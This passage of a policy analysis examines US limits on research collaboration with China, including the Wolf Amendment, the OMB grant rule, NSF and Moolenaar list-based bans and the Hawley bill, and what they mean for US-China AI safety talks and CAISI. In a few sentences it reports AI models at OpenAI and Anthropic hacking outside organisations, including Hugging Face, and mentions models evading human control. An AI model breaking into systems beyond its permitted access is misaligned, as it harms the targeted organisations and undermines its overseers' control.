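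Debevoise describes the rule as applying the Wolf Amendment to all federal assistance, as does the law firm Wiley in *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations*. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, a report for AIP's policy news service, found little resemblance except that both restrict international collaboration. The rule would be broader than the amendment, which concerns bilateral work with China, because it would reach multilateral work and many more countries. It would be narrower in that it would limit only the money an agency awards to others, while the amendment limits the agency's spending in general.

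Zhang is right about the substance, and the exceptions differ as well. Under the OMB rule, an agency head could approve a project without first consulting the FBI or notifying Congress. The rule would also remain in effect without renewal until OMB changed it. But it covers only awards, so National Science Foundation (NSF) officials could still host a Chinese delegation, which NASA officials cannot do without certification.

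### Objections and delay

The multilateral ban drew some of the most specific objections. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argued in its comment to OMB that one Chinese researcher in a consortium could force every federally funded American to leave. Physics collaborations can have more than a thousand partners, and the others would be unlikely to expel China to keep the Americans. Zhang reports that the rule could cut off grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider in Switzerland.

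Cole Donovan, the group's director of science policy, previously worked at OSTP and the State Department. He pointed out that the third category of covered countries might include allies, since the Biden administration had placed semiconductor restrictions on 17 European Union members. OMB probably does not intend that, but its wording allows it. Donovan also expected universities to limit their foreign ties and seek federal approval only when they had to. NASA managers behaved in much the same way under the Wolf Amendment.

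Stand Up for Science's other objection matters more for AI. Export controls generally exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists are free to publish and share. The group argues that research under the new restrictions would no longer qualify, so scientists might need licenses for work unrelated to China. OMB does not propose this change, and the argument depends on how the export control agencies would react.

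More than 300 organizations asked OMB to extend the comment period, which closed on July 13. The public submitted more than 340,000 comments, but they concerned the whole rule, so the total is weak evidence of opinion on foreign research.

OMB had planned to finalize the rule by October 1, but Congress blocked it with a condition in a spending law, the same device Wolf had used. Section 157 of the stopgap that President Trump signed on September 2 bars OMB from finalizing this or any similar rule through December 11, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. As in 2011, the vote was also about keeping the government open, so the margins are weak evidence of members' views of the rule.

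Despite the delay, several agencies had already put parts of the rule into their own policies and award terms, including new limits on international collaboration, according to *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*, written by Ngun (2026) for Stand Up for Science. But in November, NSF withdrew a plan to align its grantmaking with the OMB proposal, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

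On December 6, 2026, the block had five days left. None of the proposed 2027 funding bills included an extension, according to an advocacy page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Unless Congress extends the block in a full-year bill or another stopgap, OMB can finalize the rule from December 12. OMB may then face a lawsuit over its authority to issue the rule. It relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it direct the executive branch on financial management, and CRS notes that the law does not expressly let OMB bind anyone outside the government.

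### Bans based on lists

Other proposals would ban work with particular institutions instead of whole countries. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, adopted this approach first. By April 2026 it had prohibited collaboration under its fundamental research awards with any entity on a US restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026).

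NSF announced a similar policy on July 8, using 12 federal lists of restricted parties. According to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, leading researchers on an NSF project could not collaborate on it with a listed institution. During the award, they also could not hold a post at a listed institution or take research money from one. NSF planned to begin in fiscal 2027, which started on October 1. NSF's November retreat concerned the separate OMB proposal.

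A policy based on lists could still exclude most of Chinese science. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) reports that the lists include Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China. The policy would reach nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists reposted as *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

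The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) objected that the US government had drawn up the lists for other purposes. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies mainly keeps them out of military supply chains. Neither list forbids scientists to write a paper together. The newspaper is right about the law, but NSF can decide what its grants should pay for without finding an export violation.

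Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, wants Congress to write the same approach into law. In May he introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) (H.R. 8901), and Senator Jim Banks sponsored a Senate version. The bill would bar recipients of federal research awards from using them to collaborate with an entity on any of 14 named lists or similar ones, or with anyone associated with such an entity. Collaboration would include co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students. Agency heads could waive the ban for national security reasons, or for a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose that they could not reasonably achieve otherwise. They would have to notify Congress within 30 days after granting a waiver.

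The House had earlier attached Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act, which partly overlapped with the new prohibition, to its 2026 version of the annual defense bill. Two university associations complained of "enormously broad definitions". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the new prohibition to the 2027 bill. Members file many more amendments than the House adopts, so the filing alone is little evidence of the ban's chances. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

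### The case for the Wolf Amendment as a model

OMB explicitly uses the Wolf Amendment as a precedent. Moolenaar does not mention the amendment in his bill or in the statements promoting the bill, but his arguments would also support widening the amendment.

His main argument is that although Americans may be unable to stop China from learning what they publish, they need not use public money to pay for the work or train the people who do it. In *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), he says universities must not work with Chinese researchers on technologies that "could one day be used against our country". China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian expertise toward military uses, makes it hard for an American professor to know how a joint project will eventually be used.

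Moolenaar also argues that voluntary caution has failed. In *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement welcoming the NSF policy, he says that his committee spent two years publishing cases of federally funded work with listed institutions, but that most research universities still have no rule against such work. A rule that applied to every institution would stop any of them from gaining partners by being less careful than its rivals.

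The evidence of harm is uneven. In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Cassidy, Walberg, and Banks Sound Alarm on Chinese Communist Party*, the lawmakers recall that the Chinese Academy of Engineering credited a US professor's collaboration with helping China develop new materials. This is better evidence than a count of joint papers because the Chinese side itself described the benefit. Supporters also point to criminal cases. *Bill to Defund Universities With CCP Ties Gains Momentum in Congress* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites charges against three Chinese students for conspiring to smuggle biological materials into the United States, but a ban on institutional partnerships would not stop students from smuggling.

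The Wolf Amendment is easy to administer, which strengthens this case, though Moolenaar does not say so. Grant officers cannot reliably predict which machine-learning results will have military uses, and a Wolf-style ban would not require them to. But OMB's proposal would close the third-country route that the amendment leaves open, and Hawley's would close the private-funding route as well. The amendment's fairly mild effect on university research is therefore a poor guide to what either proposal would do.

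Supporters of the amendment cannot point to a leak it prevented, which is the main weakness of their case. They can fairly reply that prevented leaks are hard to observe. Still, anyone who wants to apply the same approach to AI has to argue from the general risk of working with China rather than from results at NASA.

### One AI safety project under three sets of rules

Suppose an American university and a Chinese state university want to study how to test AI models for dangerous behavior, such as helping a user build a weapon. They first plan to work with no other partners, then invite a British university to join as a full participant. The table gives the likely result under the Wolf Amendment as it stands, and under the OMB rule and the Hawley bill if they took effect as written. The results are inferences from the three texts.

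| Funder | Partners | Wolf Amendment | OMB rule | Hawley bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | US and Chinese | Only with certification | Only with an exception | Banned |
| NASA | US, Chinese and British | Allowed | Only with an exception | Banned |
| Another agency, such as NSF | US and Chinese | Allowed | Only with an exception | Banned |
| Another agency, such as NSF | US, Chinese and British | Allowed | Only with an exception | Banned |
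| Private foundation | US and Chinese | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Private foundation | US, Chinese and British | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

Other rules could still stop some of the projects marked as allowed. Export controls might apply to the models or chips. If the Chinese university were on one of NSF's 12 lists, NSF's policy would bar NSF funding even with the British partner. Private money would satisfy the OMB rule only if the American university charged none of the project's overhead to federal grants.

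None of the three texts makes an exception for safety research, so the scientists would have to use the general exceptions. An agency head could easily find that better tests for dangerous AI are in the national interest. Finding that the project posed no risk would be harder, because a method for drawing dangerous behavior out of a model can help an attacker as well as a developer. A cautious official might approve work on scoring the tests but not on designing them.

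Under the Hawley bill, the universities could not even exchange findings from separate projects. If the Chinese team found a dangerous flaw in an American model and emailed the American team about it, an American researcher who discussed the research in a reply could be fined up to $1 million.

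## What the ban suggests about US–China talks on AI safety, 2024–2026

While Congress and the White House considered wider limits on joint research, the US and Chinese governments began talks on AI. The Wolf Amendment has not stopped these talks because the officials who lead them work for agencies it does not bind. A similar rule for the government's AI testers would affect the talks much more.

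### The official talks

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of this first official dialogue as modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 that was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

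The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames the channel's staffing, because National Security Council and State Department officials led the American side, foreign ministry officials led the Chinese side, and none of these bodies had both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. Staffing may be partly responsible, but the new administration also cared much less about governing AI and might well have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

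Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the US issued no matching statement, and the two sides signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Officials next discussed AI in New York on September 20, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

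In late September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), says the next round of the dialogue will be in November.

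It is not clear that this round took place. Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention that agreement. There seems to be no news report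 of a separate session of the dialogue, or of the exchange on testing that Bessent expected.

### Whether OSTP could take part

The Wolf Amendment binds the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) but not the Treasury, whose secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua's report on the New York talks, names only one other American, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. It is unclear whether anyone from OSTP attended. Asia Society considers OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, a plausible participant because his office covers AI policy, but doubts that he has given much attention to governing the most advanced models.

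If Kratsios had wanted to join Bessent in New York, the certification route would have required OSTP to send Congress an agenda by August 21, thirty days before the talks. But in September it was still uncertain whether the talks would cover AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the liberal think tank Center for American Progress published shortly before the talks, mentions a report that they would not.

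OSTP would also have had to meet the "no risk" condition. That might be possible for a general conversation about human control, but it would be much harder for the exchange on testing methods that Bessent wanted. Neither the Chinese announcements nor Berkowitz's report of the American one mentions a certification, but this is only weak evidence that OSTP didn't make one, since the notice goes to congressional committees and the FBI.

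Kratsios could instead have relied on the Justice Department's 2011 opinion that Congress cannot use a funding condition to choose the president's negotiators. If the department still holds that view, he could have joined the delegation without certifying anything, and his staff could have prepared for the meeting. The opinion would not cover work that carried out an agreement, such as a joint test of a model. The incident channel falls in between, because warning Beijing about a runaway AI system looks like diplomacy, but spending the next week helping Chinese engineers trace it looks more like joint technical work.

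Relying on the opinion would also be politically risky, because GAO found the same kind of meeting unlawful in 2011 and House appropriators sought to cut OSTP's budget. Leaving OSTP out of the talks is easier. But the Treasury has little background in AI, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part.

### What a similar rider would do to CAISI

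Asia Society says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, and thinks that serious talks with China will have to include it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models.

The Wolf Amendment does not apply to the Commerce Department, but Congress could add CAISI to the rider with only a few words. The effects below are inferences from the rider's current text and NASA's experience.

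Under a Wolf-style rider, CAISI would need a certification for almost any useful exchange with Chinese officials alone. For example, the Center for American Progress wanted the American side to open the September talks with a technical briefing on a recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models. CAISI would be an obvious choice to help give that briefing, but a careful official could hardly certify that explaining how a model broke into a company's computers posed no risk of giving China anything with security implications.

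CAISI's staff could still meet Chinese experts if a third country took part. They could probably also test Chinese models that anyone can download, but the licenses that usually come with open models might be a problem. Caltech's guidance on the NASA ban forbids NASA staff to agree to terms for access to Chinese data.

CAISI's staff might avoid contact that the rider allowed, as NASA's did. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. After these interventions, CAISI would be unlikely to ask Congress for permission to brief Chinese officials.

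Private laboratories could carry on as before, because a rider of this kind only withholds an agency's money. A call from an Anthropic researcher to a counterpart at a Chinese company uses no CAISI funds, though export controls would still limit what the two could share, and Hawley's bill would forbid much of the conversation. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. That plan could go ahead with CAISI under a rider, but the government's own testers would have to learn about Chinese practice secondhand.

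Unofficial dialogue between scholars and former officials would also continue. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced models, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. *Ahead of Beijing*, by former US officials Kelly and Beall, describes preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing on loss of control, meaning AI that humans can no longer direct or stop. Participants in such meetings can find common ground, but they can't commit either government to anything.

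### Testing the warning

An essay on space from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues that the Wolf Amendment pushed China to accelerate its space program, and that cooperation would have shown the United States what China's space agency could do and opened lines of communication. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar case for contact on AI but does not mention the amendment. Treating the amendment as a warning about AI talks is therefore an inference from the two arguments.

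The claim that exclusion speeds up a rival is the weakest part of the warning. China had planned its space station long before the ban. It is already racing to build advanced AI, and canceling a safety meeting seems unlikely to make it go faster.

People who believe that exclusion backfires in AI usually point to chip export controls. Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. Supporters reply that China still has far less computing power than it would otherwise have. Sheehan partly supports both sides, saying that the controls have left Chinese researchers with much less computing power but that they have been very inventive anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved after Shenzhen. But export controls withhold a scarce input that every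 AI developer needs, which gives a country a strong reason to make its own. The Wolf Amendment withholds contact, which creates no comparable reason to build anything. Even if the controls have backfired, that is weak evidence that a ban on talks would.

The warning about lost knowledge holds up better. Sheehan argues that if leaders have no information about the other side's testing, they will assume it has abandoned safety to win the race. Aliberti made the same point about American analysts and China's space program. Sheehan adds that officials don't have to believe what the other side tells them, because they can soon tell from a detailed conversation whether it has thought seriously about a risk. The conversation won't show whether the other side will act, but an American who asks how a Chinese laboratory checks whether its models can evade human control will learn something even from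 a vague answer.

A ban would also give Beijing an excuse for secrecy about AI. The Secure World Foundation says the Wolf Amendment has let Chinese officials blame the United States when others criticize their secrecy about space. China's state broadcaster had already made a similar argument about AI before the September talks, saying that Washington should investigate its own companies before asking China to disclose risks.

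The space record offers little evidence about emergencies. When debris damaged Shenzhou-20, China solved the problem without American help, so the incident didn't show what harm the ban could do in a worse case. An AI emergency could involve the other country much sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organizations. If a model did the same to a Chinese hospital or power company, it could look like an American attack. Officials would have only hours to explain, too little time to comply with a rule that requires 30 days' notice.

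The current amendment allows the new incident channel as long as agencies other than OSTP run it. A rider on CAISI would also allow it, but might prevent the people best able to explain a message from helping to write it. The channel's usefulness is also uncertain. The Center for American Progress, which recommended such a channel, concedes that the two countries have a mixed record of using emergency phone lines.

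### How AI differs from space

The Wolf Amendment applied to NASA, the agency that ran America's civil space program. A similar ban on CAISI would not cover the companies that build the most advanced models, so it would do less to contain American knowledge than the NASA ban could. It would also leave the government less able to learn about China's AI expertise.

Much knowledge about AI also spreads without any cooperation. Researchers publish papers, and Chinese companies release open models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for anyone to download. White House officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. A company can do that from an ordinary account, without meeting an American official. If distillation is the main worry, limiting access to the models would help more than banning talks.

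AI also changes much faster. China took thirty years to go from deciding to build a space station to finishing it, so a certification delay of a few months made little difference. In June 2026 the White House asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before release. If CAISI found a danger on the first day and immediately gave notice that it wanted to warn China, the notice period would end just as the model came out.

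China's position is also stronger than it was when Congress passed the ban. At that time China had not yet launched its first small test station, and the United States could reasonably think it had more to teach than to learn. In AI, the United States probably still leads in testing for dangerous capabilities, though Sheehan doubts that the lead will last. China has more experience with regulation, and already requires companies to register and test models and to label AI-generated content. Americans would not want to copy the censorship that comes with these rules, but they could learn from how the testing works.

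The case for a ban is stronger for AI than for space in one respect, because knowledge about AI safety can also make models more capable. Testing whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, can come close to teaching it how. Space cooperation has the same problem, since rocket technology can be used in missiles, but the docking standard Bolden took to China was fairly harmless. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure either effect that precisely, and whoever weighs them would have to decide before knowing how the other side would use the technique.

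The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their latest research on controlling AI models and on alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into their open models. It also argues that better alignment and control techniques give a country or company no lasting competitive advantage. That claim is probably too strong, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product and a more useful weapon. The argument for sharing is stronger for methods that detect dangerous behavior than for methods that make a model more obedient.

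### Skepticism and modest goals

Skeptics can point to a poor record. In two and a half years, official talks have produced one understanding about nuclear weapons, an incident channel whose uses are unclear and, if Bessent is right, an unwritten agreement on military decisions. Thorbecke (2026) says in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that most people assume cooperation with Beijing on these risks is impossible, but sees a narrow opening for it. The Geneva channel's collapse also fits Cheng and Pace's argument that cooperation in space follows good relations rather than creating them.

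Neither government seems willing to slow down for the other. On September 8, less than two weeks before leading the New York talks, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

China might also use the talks to seek relief from export controls. Its state broadcaster wanted them to begin by distinguishing "genuine security threats" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress accepts that starting point, but China could use the distinction to argue that the chip controls are only about competition. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that adopts such measures as a concession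 will carry them out halfheartedly.

Even sincere promises might fail. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who understand advanced models are not the officials with authority. A similar gap seems to have been the problem when Chinese scientists promised NASA advance warning of a crash on the Moon and no warning came. Skeptics can reasonably conclude that an agreement reached by experts would be worth little, and that one reached by politicians might be impossible to carry out.

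These arguments are stronger against a binding treaty than against talks. Sheehan does not expect a treaty soon. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two countries would share some information about new threats and how to test for them, and treat any binding agreement as a bonus. Asia Society expects similarly limited cooperation to emerge over at least one to two years, starting with risks that both governments already recognize, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

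This approach requires little trust but does depend on regular contact between people who understand the technology. If technical exchanges prove too risky, Sheehan's fallback is to discuss only broad approaches to testing. A Wolf-style rider would push officials toward that fallback from the start, because a general conversation is much easier to certify than a warning about a particular flaw.
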